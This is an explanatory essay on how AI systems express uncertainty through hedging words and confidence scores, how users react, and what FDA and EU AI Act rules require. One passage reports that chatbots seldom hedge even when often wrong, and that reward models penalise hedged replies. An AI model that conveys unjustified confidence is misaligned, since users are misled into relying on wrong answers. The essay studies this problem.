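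They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. This rule fits Duan and colleagues' list of average human readings fairly well. "Likely" averages 0.66, so the rule predicts 0.83 for "very likely", and the list gives 0.85. "Unlikely" averages 0.20, so the rule predicts 0.10 for "very unlikely", and the list gives 0.12.

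The average reading of "likely" can be the same in two groups of doctors even if the doctors within each group differ widely. A chatbot's user is one person, whose reading may be far from the average. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which suggest that each person interprets such words fairly consistently, but that people differ a lot from one another. One reader might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Some researchers doubt that even one person's readings are consistent.

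"Possible" is the worst case, and Mosteller and Youtz treated it as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Some readers put it close to zero, presumably because they take it to mean only "not impossible", and others put it near 50%. An average hides this split. If a quarter of readers took "possible" to mean 5% and the rest 48%, the average would be about 37%, which none of them had in mind.

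Context also affects how people interpret these words. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which people thought "possible" indicated a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. People also give a phrase a higher value when it describes a frequent event than when it describes a rare one. Speakers sometimes hedge for reasons other than doubt. For example, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" can be a polite way to tell someone that they certainly did. A reader who expects a chatbot to be tactful may therefore mistake a real warning for politeness.

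### Fixed vocabularies and words with numbers

Organisations that report uncertain judgements have tried to solve this problem by assigning an official meaning to each phrase. Dhami and Mandel (2021) recount in *Words or numbers?* that intelligence organisations set rules for communicating probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq. Nearly all chose standardised wording. The US rules, ICD 203, give a range for each of seven probability phrases, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar scale, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted for its own reports.

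Official definitions of probability phrases have little effect on readers who keep using their own. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments with the IPCC scale in which people often interpreted the phrases differently from the official definitions. Their estimates were too low for high-probability phrases and too high for low-probability ones, and some people reversed the order of the phrases. Giving them the table that converts phrases to numbers helped only slightly.

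The numbers work better when readers cannot avoid them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 phrases on 924 people. One group saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Others could click to open the full table or hover over the phrase to see its range, and a control group saw only the words. Only the brackets helped substantially. With them, an average of 66% of readings matched the official meaning, compared with 32% in the control group.

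This result supports pairing words with numbers, but it also supports much of the case for scores, because the numbers produced the improvement. Even with the range printed next to the phrase, a third of readings did not match it. The pairing does keep two of the advantages claimed for words, since the statement still reads as ordinary prose and a range avoids false precision.

However, a range can be too wide to guide a decision. If the system calls an error "very unlikely (5–20%)", a user who should check any answer with more than a 10% risk of error cannot tell whether to check this one. An organisation could choose narrower ranges, but it would need more phrases, and readers would find them harder to tell apart.

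Another approach is to start from the meanings people already give the words. Mosteller and Youtz did this when they proposed official meanings based on their averages. Wintle and colleagues asked participants what range they would assign to each ICD 203 phrase, and built alternative vocabularies from the replies. Readers should have to adjust less to such a vocabulary, though this doesn't work for a word like "possible", because people are split on what it means.

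### How language models read the words

A chatbot also has to use each phrase in the sense its readers expect. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested whether models and people interpret the phrases alike. They asked 19 models to assign a probability from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They repeated every question ten times and compared the averages with those of Mosteller and Youtz.

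The models generally ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. When Petridis and colleagues asked for a reason as well as a number, several advanced models varied more from one reply to the next on "possible", though hardly at all on most other words. This would fit a split like the one among people, but ten replies per model are too few to show two separate clusters.

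Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher values than people did. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, because people put "unlikely" closer to 0 than they put "likely" to 100. The models' averages add up to about 96, so the two words are almost symmetrical around 50. The difference between models and people averages about five points per word. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", and the word has the same value when the model writes it as when it reads it, a patient will think the risk is slightly lower than the model's own estimate. Petridis and colleagues warn that this could matter in medicine, but five points is small compared with the differences between individual readers. They found only weak evidence that the gap is larger for negative words than for positive ones.

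A second test checked whether each model converts between numbers and phrases consistently. The model was given a number and replied with a phrase, then was given that phrase in a separate query and replied with a number. If a model turns 88 into "very likely" and then "very likely" into 85, its error is 3. A model that always answered 50 in the second step would have an average error of 25, since the starting numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of phrases. With ten phrases that stand for evenly spaced numbers, the lowest possible average error is 25 divided by 10, or 2.5.

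GPT-5.5 had an average error of 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 6.6. Four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, had errors of 26 to 28 and would have done better by always answering 50. Within the same family, larger models mostly did better than smaller ones.

Petridis and colleagues presented the expressions on their own, with one fixed form of instructions. In practice, a hedge is always attached to a claim, and the claim can change how a model interprets the hedge. They cite a 2024 experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a statement the models judged to be true. People showed the same bias, but to a much smaller degree. The human averages are also decades old, so some of the difference between models and people could be due to changes in English.

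### How language models use the words

A model could map "very likely" to 85% and still use the phrase in answers that are usually wrong. Duan and colleagues therefore developed VOCAL, a method that uses a model's past answers to assign each phrase the value that best explains which answers were correct.

Duan and colleagues first collected answers from the model. They gave it a list of hedges and asked it to work some of them into its answer, then to list the ones it used and state its final answer separately. They did this for 300 training questions from each of six question sets, including ones on school mathematics, science and medicine, and marked each final answer right or wrong.

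Next, every phrase gets an adjustable value between 0 and 1. The confidence of an answer, *c*, is the average of the values of the phrases in it. A loss function measures how badly that confidence fits the result:

loss = −*z* ln *c* − (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *c*)

Here *z* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.11 to the loss and a wrong one adds 2.30, so the loss penalizes confident errors heavily. The program adjusts the values of all the phrases step by step to make the average loss as small as it can.

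A phrase that always appears alone gets a value equal to the share of its answers that were right. If "I think" appears alone in ten answers and six are right, the average loss is lowest when the phrase has a value of 0.6. The loss is then 0.67, compared with 0.98 at a value of 0.9. If "I'm sure" appears alone in ten answers and nine are right, its value is 0.9.

An answer that contains both phrases would have a confidence of 0.75. If ten more answers contain both and only five are right, 0.75 is too high, and the program has to lower the values of the two phrases. The best compromise for all 30 answers is about 0.50 for "I think" and 0.85 for "I'm sure", so neither value still matches the share of right answers among those that contain only that phrase.

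Rare phrases need an extra step, because two or three answers are too few to estimate a phrase's value reliably. VOCAL adds a penalty when similar phrases have different values, which moves a rare phrase's value toward those of similar, more common phrases. It measures similarity by the "3-grams" that two phrases share. These are apparently three-letter sequences, since many of the phrases have fewer than three words. This measures spelling rather than meaning. "Very likely" shares more than half of its three-letter sequences with "very unlikely", while it shares none with "highly probable". The penalty is small, but it can move the values of opposite phrases closer together.

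The fitted values separated right answers from wrong ones better than values based on human readings did. The difference was clearest for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on school mathematics. With the human values, its AUROC was 0.41, which means it tended to word its wrong answers slightly more confidently than its right ones. VOCAL raised this to about 0.6. The human values still did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well for others, with AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72 on science questions.

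Duan and colleagues also list GPT-4o's fitted values for 11 phrases on the science questions. "Almost certain" has a value of 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for people, "very likely" has 0.36 and 0.85, and "likely" has 0 and 0.66. They conclude that the model's hedges mean something very different from people's.

The size of these differences is doubtful. The lowest value is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and all the others are multiples of 1/31 to three decimal places. Success rates for 11 phrases used with different frequency are unlikely to produce this pattern, but rounding a narrow range of values and then stretching it to fill the scale could easily do so. In that case, the 0.36 for "very likely" would mean only that the phrase ranked low on the list, not that GPT-4o was right 36% of the time when it wrote it. Stretching the values would not affect the AUROC results.

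A fitted table is useful only if the model uses each phrase consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. The models could use words differently from people, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever they were confident, as long as they did so consistently.

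Liu and Cohan measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of the model's other sampled answers that did not contradict it. They defined the value of a hedge as the average confidence of the sentences that contained it, so if "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value was 0.7. They then compared this value with the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 for new questions from the same set and between 0.12 and 0.29 for questions from a different set. For most models, hedges also had higher values on question sets where the model's answers were more accurate, so the same phrase stood for more confidence on easier questions.

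The order of the phrases seemed more stable partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rank correlation between question sets was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 when they left out sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. These models were fairly consistent about whether to hedge but much less so about which hedge to use. To rely on fine distinctions between phrases, a developer would have to fit a new table for each task or train the model to hedge more faithfully.

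### How phrasing affects users

Users can react to a hedge without turning it into a number. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this reaction in late 2023 with 25 people in the United States. Participants saw 106 trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries. For each, they saw only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". They had only this phrasing to guide them when choosing whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

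Reliance ran from 0% for openings such as "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" to 100% for "I know it's". In between, it did not always follow the numbers people assign to the words. The table compares some of the openings with the average human readings that Duan and colleagues compiled for the same or nearly the same phrases:

| Opening | Average human reading | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
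| "Maybe it's" | 0.45 | 16% |
| "It is possible it's" | 0.46 | 20% |
| "It is probable it's" | 0.68 | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 0.63 | 44% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 0.85 | 56% |
| "It is likely it's" | 0.66 | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 0.83 | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 0.96 | 96% |

Each participant accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little, such as the one between "I'm confident it's" at 92% and "I am confident it's" at 100%. But six people relied on "probable" and 17 on "likely", although the two words have almost the same average reading. Perhaps "it is probable it's" sounds odd. A designer cannot predict how people will act on a phrase from its average reading.

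People also relied on plain statements with no hedge 86% of the time, nearly as often as on confident ones (89%) and far more often than on hedged ones (10%). A chatbot that leaves out hedges therefore sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues found that nine models of the time expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of answers unless the prompt encouraged it. Duan and colleagues found that newer models can hedge in varied ways when asked, but the problem persisted after 2023. In a March 2025 test cited by Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT tried to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its replies.

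Training may be partly to blame. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores replies by predicting what human raters would prefer. Zhou and colleagues found that one such program gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, confident ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. The human choices it was trained on showed a slight bias against hedged text and none in favour of confident text.

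In a second experiment, people learned to use hedges well when the hedges were reliable. New participants answered 50 questions, with feedback after each. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. One group saw confident phrases only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and made the best choice 97% of the time. A second group saw confident phrases on five wrong answers in the first 20 questions. They made the best choice 76% of the time in those questions and only 86% afterwards, even though the phrasing was then completely reliable. A third group saw hedges on five right answers in the first 20 questions instead, and went from 66% in those questions to 98% afterwards.

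Unjustified confidence did more lasting damage than unjustified doubt. The scores probably overstate how well ordinary users would do, because Zhou and colleagues removed the weakest 20% of participants to exclude people who were not trying. Also, no real model's hedges perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

Whether a hedge is in the first person may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Some of the engine's answers had first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") and others had impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but..."). First-person hedges made people less confident in the system, less inclined to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. Further analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though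 they still accepted some.

Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This does not show that the first person works better, since an effect can reach significance in one group and miss it in another by chance. Kim and colleagues concluded more cautiously that exact wording matters and that developers should test it on users before releasing a system widely.

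Microsoft, where most of that study took place, has since turned it into advice for designers. *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and should be tested with the system's actual users. One of its sample phrases, "I am 60% confident that…", includes a number.

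## The case against certainty without reasons

A user who reads "I am 60% confident that…" or "I'm not sure, but…" still doesn't know why the system is unsure. Some researchers consider both formats inadequate because users often need the reason to decide what to do next. Four arguments support this view, and all apply to hedges as much as to numbers.

### The score comes from the model in doubt

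A person who doubts an AI's prediction may look to its confidence score for reassurance. Le and colleagues object that the score is "just another model output", so users may want to know why the model is confident before accepting that it should be. They describe a model that is 70% confident that an employee will leave the company. A sceptical user might ask why the score is 70% and not 40%, but couldn't find out from the score alone.

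The argument is that a program's prediction and its confidence score come from the same calculation, so a fault in that calculation can distort both. Suppose a program that screens photographs of moles has learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because the doctors who took its training photographs mostly measured the moles that worried them. If somebody photographs a harmless mole next to a ruler, the program will predict cancer with high confidence. Stating the score in words would not help, because the program would write "almost certainly". A user who learned that the prediction depended mainly on the ruler would know to ignore both the prediction and the score.

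Defenders of scores can reply that nobody has to take them on trust, because developers can test whether they are calibrated. A calibrated score matches how often the model is right, however the model arrived at it. People also rely on thermometers without knowing how they work. They can add that explanations are produced by software too, sometimes by the same model, so rejecting scores just because they are model outputs would mean rejecting most explanations as well.

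This is a good reply as long as new cases resemble the ones in the test. Suppose the program gives a score of 90% to moles photographed with a ruler. At the clinic that supplied the test photographs, 90 out of 100 such moles are cancerous, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. At another clinic, where doctors measure every mole, only 20 out of 100 might be cancerous, but the program will still give them 90%. If the second clinic had only the scores, it would need to collect outcomes for some time to discover that they were too high, whereas a doctor who saw that the program was relying on the ruler could object on the first day.

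Users can also misread a score if they don't know what kind of number it is. Le and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts that a person earns less than $50,000, with a confidence of 57.8%. This score is the margin between the probabilities of the two possible answers, so the model's probability for its answer was about 79%. A user who took 57.8% to be that probability would think the prediction was little better than a coin toss. A clear label would prevent this mistake without explaining anything about the individual case.

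Le and colleagues also tested explanations on 180 people, but the comparison group saw neither a score nor an explanation. The experiment therefore can't show whether a score with reasons is better than a score alone.

### Three patients at 60%

Suppose a model diagnoses three patients, each with a confidence of 60%. Ana's scan is blurred. Ben has a condition that was rare in the training data. Chloe's two tests point to different diagnoses.

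A doctor can't tell from a score of 60%, or from the word "probably", why a model is uncertain, and the right next step depends on the reason. Ana needs another scan because her first one was unclear. The model has seen too few cases like Ben's for a sharper scan to help, so the doctor should ask a specialist who knows the condition. Chloe's tests conflict, so the doctor has to find out which one is misleading, perhaps by ordering a third.

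An example with invented costs shows how much this can matter. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 100, so acting on a model's answer that has a 60% chance of being correct costs 40 on average. A new scan costs 10, a third test 15 and a specialist 25. A step that addresses the cause of the uncertainty raises the chance of a correct diagnosis to 95%, and any other step leaves it at 60%. The specialist can help all three patients.

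| Next step | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| New scan for everyone | 15 | 50 | 50 | 115 |
| Third test for everyone | 55 | 55 | 20 | 130 |
| Specialist for everyone | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Step that fits the cause | 15 | 30 | 20 | 65 |

A doctor who knows only the scores should send all three patients to the specialist, at a total cost of 90. Trying a new scan first, and calling the specialist if the score stays at 60%, would cost 95. A doctor who also knows the causes can bring the total down to 65.

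The table also supports a reply to the argument. Sending everyone to the specialist saves 30 of the possible 55 without any reasons, and if the specialist were the only help available, knowing the causes would make no difference. A wrong reason can also be worse than none. If the software wrongly attributed Ben's score to a blurred scan, the doctor would order another scan, and the expected cost for Ben would be 50 instead of 30.

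A label can also leave out how much data is behind a prediction. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, built a decision tree from 2,279 patient records to predict who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, in this case about factors such as age, cholesterol and alcohol. It can label two patients "low risk" even though one belongs to a group of 1,519 records and the other to a group of 19. The tree's overall accuracy of 92% does not reveal this difference, because it is the same for both patients. A designer could solve this problem by putting a count or a range next to the label.

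More numbers are less useful when the uncertainty comes from conflicting evidence. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) criticizes programs that check a claim against several passages of text and express their uncertainty only as a score or a hedge. These programs don't show users which passages disagree, so users cannot resolve the disagreement.

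Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. If these are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.95 nats. Swapping the probabilities of "refutes" and "neutral" leaves the entropy unchanged, because entropy does not depend on which verdict has which probability. Yet a split between "supports" and "refutes" suggests the evidence passages conflict, and the user should work out which source is more reliable. A split between "supports" and "neutral" suggests the passages may not settle the claim, and the user should look for better ones. Printing all three probabilities would show which kind of split it is, but not which sentences caused it.

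Flynn (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, summarises a paper by Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues. Delacroix and colleagues accept that numbers are useful for some kinds of uncertainty, such as whether an infection is bacterial, but argue that no percentage can capture uncertainty about how to interpret a situation. For example, a medical AI might be highly confident about a patient's symptoms and miss signs of domestic abuse. Instead of a score, they would have the system suggest that the doctor consider the patient's social circumstances and ask open-ended questions.

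That suggestion is advice, though, not a reason for a score. A high score for a diagnosis of "broken wrist" applies to the fracture, not to how it happened. A model could give a separate probability for abuse, but the doctor would still have to decide whether asking about it might put the patient in danger. No explanation of the model's confidence could settle that either, because it depends on the possible harm from acting.

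### Combining a score with other evidence

Users often know something about a case that the model may not. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis with a score of 80%, and the doctor has a lab result that is four times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. How confident should the doctor be in the diagnosis?

If the model did not use the lab result, the answer is 50%. Of 100 patients with a score of 80%, the model is right about 80 and wrong about 20. Say the lab result occurs in 20% of the cases where the model is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. That makes 16 patients in each group, so among the patients with this result the model is right half the time. The same calculation works with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

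new odds = (80 / 20) × (1 / 4) = 1, or 50%.

If the model had already given the lab result its proper weight, the probability is still 80%, and lowering it to 50% would count the same evidence twice. The doctor sees "80%" on the screen whether or not the model used the result. If a check costs 10 and an error costs 40, the doctor should accept any diagnosis above 75%, so the right decision depends on whether the model had already accounted for the lab result, which the score does not show.

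In an intermediate case, the model may have used a symptom that often goes with the lab result. Once the symptom is taken into account, the result might be only twice as likely when the model is wrong, and the doctor's confidence should then be 67%. To reach that figure, the doctor would need to know roughly what evidence the model had used and how that evidence was related to the lab result.

Sivaprasad and Reiter looked at feedback from 44 users of OPIS, a public website that predicts the chance of having a baby through in-vitro fertilisation (IVF). For one set of answers, the website gives a chance of 35.04%, explained as about 35 out of 100 couples having a baby after one complete cycle of treatment. Of the 37 patients who gave feedback, 24% did not understand what their results meant. The most common theme in the patients' comments was whether the prediction still applied to them, given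 other facts about themselves that might be important.

Whether a user should adjust an OPIS prediction for something she knows depends on what it is. OPIS already uses a woman's age, so she should not lower the prediction again because she is 40. It doesn't use smoking or body weight, which also affect fertility, so a smoker may have good reason to lower it. The tool is based on data from the United Kingdom between 1999 and 2008, and treatment has improved since then, which is a reason to raise it. The percentage doesn't account for smoking, body weight or better treatment, and neither would a phrase like "a moderate chance".

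On a website with a short form, a list of inputs is mostly enough for these users, and a designer can print it once for everybody. But when a language model has read a patient's whole file, the doctor can't tell from such a list whether a lab result on page 40 affected the answer. The doctor could point out the result and ask for a new score, which would help if the model then gave the result its proper weight.

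The argument also depends on people adjusting their confidence sensibly once they know what information the model used, and they may not. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants who knew that the AI lacked a person's marital status followed it about as often as participants whose AI had that information.

### Contesting a decision

So far the person reading the score has also made the decision, but a loan applicant has the decision made for her. Suppose a bank turns her down because a model gives an 82% chance that she will fail to repay. She may be sure that the figure is wrong, but she has no way to show it. If the bank told her that the model counted three missed payments in March, she could produce statements proving that the account with those missed payments belonged to someone else with the same name.

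BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues on behalf of European consumer organisations that people who do not know why a decision was taken cannot challenge it, even if it is unfair, discriminatory or mistaken. The argument rests on two premises: people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and a challenge has to identify something that went wrong, such as a false record or an irrelevant factor. A score of "82%" or a label of "high risk" does not identify any such problem.

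Good calibration does not remove the difficulty. If the bank's scores are perfectly calibrated, 18 out of every 100 applicants with this score would have repaid. The bank refuses each of them a loan because of a prediction that is wrong in their case. They never get the chance to prove it wrong, and the bank never finds out, so it is hard to check whether the scores are calibrated for the people the bank turns away.

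A defender of scores could answer that the applicant needs reasons for the decision, not for the model's confidence, since she could contest the missed payments without seeing a score. This is largely right, but the two kinds of reasons overlap when a lender refuses everyone above a cut-off, because whatever raised the score also caused the refusal.

Explaining single decisions is also a poor way to uncover discrimination. A woman who learns that a bank refused her because of her short employment history cannot tell whether it lends to men with the same history. Somebody would have to compare many decisions. An individual explanation is most useful against mistakes about the individual, and even then an employee must have the authority to correct them.

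### When a score is enough

A more general reply to these arguments is that a person who has no other information, and only has to choose whether to act, needs just a calibrated score. As with the decision whether to check an answer, the stakes determine a threshold, and the person should act if the score is above it. The reasons for the score do not affect this rule, so the choice should be the same for any two predictions with the same score and stakes. If the only question were whether to start the same treatment, at the same stakes, for Ana, Ben and Chloe, it would not matter that one had a blurred scan and another had conflicting tests.

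People often make decisions using only a confidence score. Somebody who sees an 80% chance of rain can decide to take an umbrella without knowing anything about air pressure. Similarly, an email program can move messages above a certain score to the spam folder, and a moderator with two seconds for each post can rely on the score alone. In these cases, reasons take time to read and can lead people to a worse choice if they treat a plausible reason as extra evidence.

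The reply is correct only when the score is calibrated for cases like the present one and the user has no other information and just two options. Doctors usually have information of their own and more than two options, and someone reading a chatbot's answer can nearly always look it up. The case for reasons is therefore strongest in professional work and weakest in quick, repeated choices with low stakes.

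### FDA guidance on clinical software

In the United States, a doctor's ability to examine the basis of a recommendation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on a 2016 law that exempts some software from the definition of a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists four criteria, and exempt software has to meet them all:

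- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
- Its purpose includes enabling them to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last criterion is a condition for exemption, not a general duty to explain. Software that fails it can still be sold, but the FDA treats it as a device. Explanations do not guarantee exemption either, because a program that reads scans is a device however well it explains its conclusions.

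To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm and what data they used. For each patient, the software should also present relevant "knowns/unknowns", including missing or corrupted data. A doctor could use the list of inputs to see whether a program had access to a lab result, and the note on data quality to spot a faulty measurement. None of these recommendations mentions a confidence score. They are not binding, and a developer may satisfy the law in another way.

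The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight and blood pressure, provided the program meets the other conditions. A program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours would remain under its oversight. The agency reasons that people are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, when they have to act fast.

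*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The exemption covers only tools for health professionals, so software that gives such recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device even if it explains them well.

### The EU AI Act

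The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, these include certain systems used in education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration, and some that are part of regulated products. Draft guidelines from the European Commission indicate that human involvement does not change this classification, so a company could not avoid it by having an employee approve each decision.

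The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what developers of high-risk systems must give deployers, the organisations that use them. The systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions must state the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect it and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article therefore does not require an explanation of every output. It also does not mention confidence scores, and the accuracy figure it requires is for the whole system, not for single outputs.

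According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act makes developers responsible for enabling this awareness. But people who know about the bias can still be affected by it, and those who can override an output still have to work out when to do so. The article gives "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what overseers might take into account, but doesn't specify any.

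Only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes it as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer has to provide them, so the applicant would ask the bank, not the company that built its model.

The right covers only decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

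BEUC, which campaigned for the article, says the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The text requires less. A bare "82%" would hardly explain the main elements of a refusal, but the article does not require the bank to explain how the model calculated the figure or why the model's confidence was high.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the delay came partly because the technical standards for these systems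 were not ready.

Article 86's status is less clear. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list it among the postponed provisions, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. Someone refused a loan in late 2026 may therefore be unable to use the right.

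## Methods for explaining a confidence score

Researchers have developed several ways to explain why a system is confident or unsure, though neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act prescribes one. Some methods divide the uncertainty into two broad kinds, while others look for the facts or passages of text that cause it.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

An AI system can be unsure because noise makes the case itself unclear (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the system has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). The right training examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty remains however many examples developers add. Of the three patients in the previous section whose diagnoses all had a score of 60%, Ana has a blurred scan, which causes aleatoric uncertainty, and Ben has a condition that was rare in the training data, which causes epistemic uncertainty.

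A single probability from one model can't show whether a case is noisy or the training data leave the answer open. The usual solution is an ensemble, a set of models that developers train for the same task, often from different random starting points. The models should all give middling probabilities to a noisy case, but they may be confident of different answers if the training data leave the answer open. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that ensembles of neural networks typically have only five to ten members, because each takes a lot of computation to train.

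The standard calculation uses entropy. For *M* models with predictions p₁ to p_M and an average prediction p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/*M*) Σₘ H(pₘ) + *I*

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' individual entropies represents noise, because knowing which model to believe would not remove this uncertainty. The remainder, *I*, is called mutual information. It measures how much the models disagree and represents lack of knowledge.

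Suppose two models each estimate the chance that a patient has a disease:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total entropy (nats) | Noise | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

A display showing only the average would print "50%" for all three pairs. When both models output 50%, both indicate that the information about this patient isn't enough to answer the question, so the doctor needs better information. When one outputs 0% and the other 100%, at least one is badly wrong, and training on more cases like this one should correct it.

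### Problems with the split

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that the two parts measure what their names suggest. Suppose the predictions of a large ensemble are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a common way to represent complete ignorance. The average is again 50% and the total entropy 0.69 nats, but the formula assigns 0.50 to noise and only 0.19 to lack of knowledge. They argue that complete ignorance should have the highest possible value for lack of knowledge, yet the pair at 0% and 100% scores much higher. They also object that the figure for noise is unfounded, because an ensemble with no information about a case can't show how noisy the case is. The true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.69.

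The formula does measure something narrower, which is how much of the uncertainty about the patient would disappear if someone revealed which model was right. All of it would disappear for the pair at 0% and 100%, but most would remain on average for the evenly spread ensemble, because the right model might be one that predicts 50%. A developer could use that figure to decide which cases to collect, but telling a doctor that it shows how little the system knows would be misleading.

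The problem remains when variance replaces entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a split based on variance and describes it as free of the flaws in mutual information. But the variance of the predictions is 0.25 for the pair at 0% and 100% and about 0.08 for the even spread, so complete ignorance still gets the lower value.

In practice, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. Some of this is unavoidable, because noisy cases are often also unfamiliar. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found a rank correlation of up to 0.45 between the actual noise in an image and the estimated lack of knowledge. The correlations between the two estimates were often far higher, probably because the standard formula calculates both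 from the same model outputs.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what information the developer chose to give the model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this boundary a modelling convention, not a property of the data. If a model that predicts heart disease has no information about smoking, the difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers looks like noise. Once the developer adds a question about smoking, the model can learn the difference.

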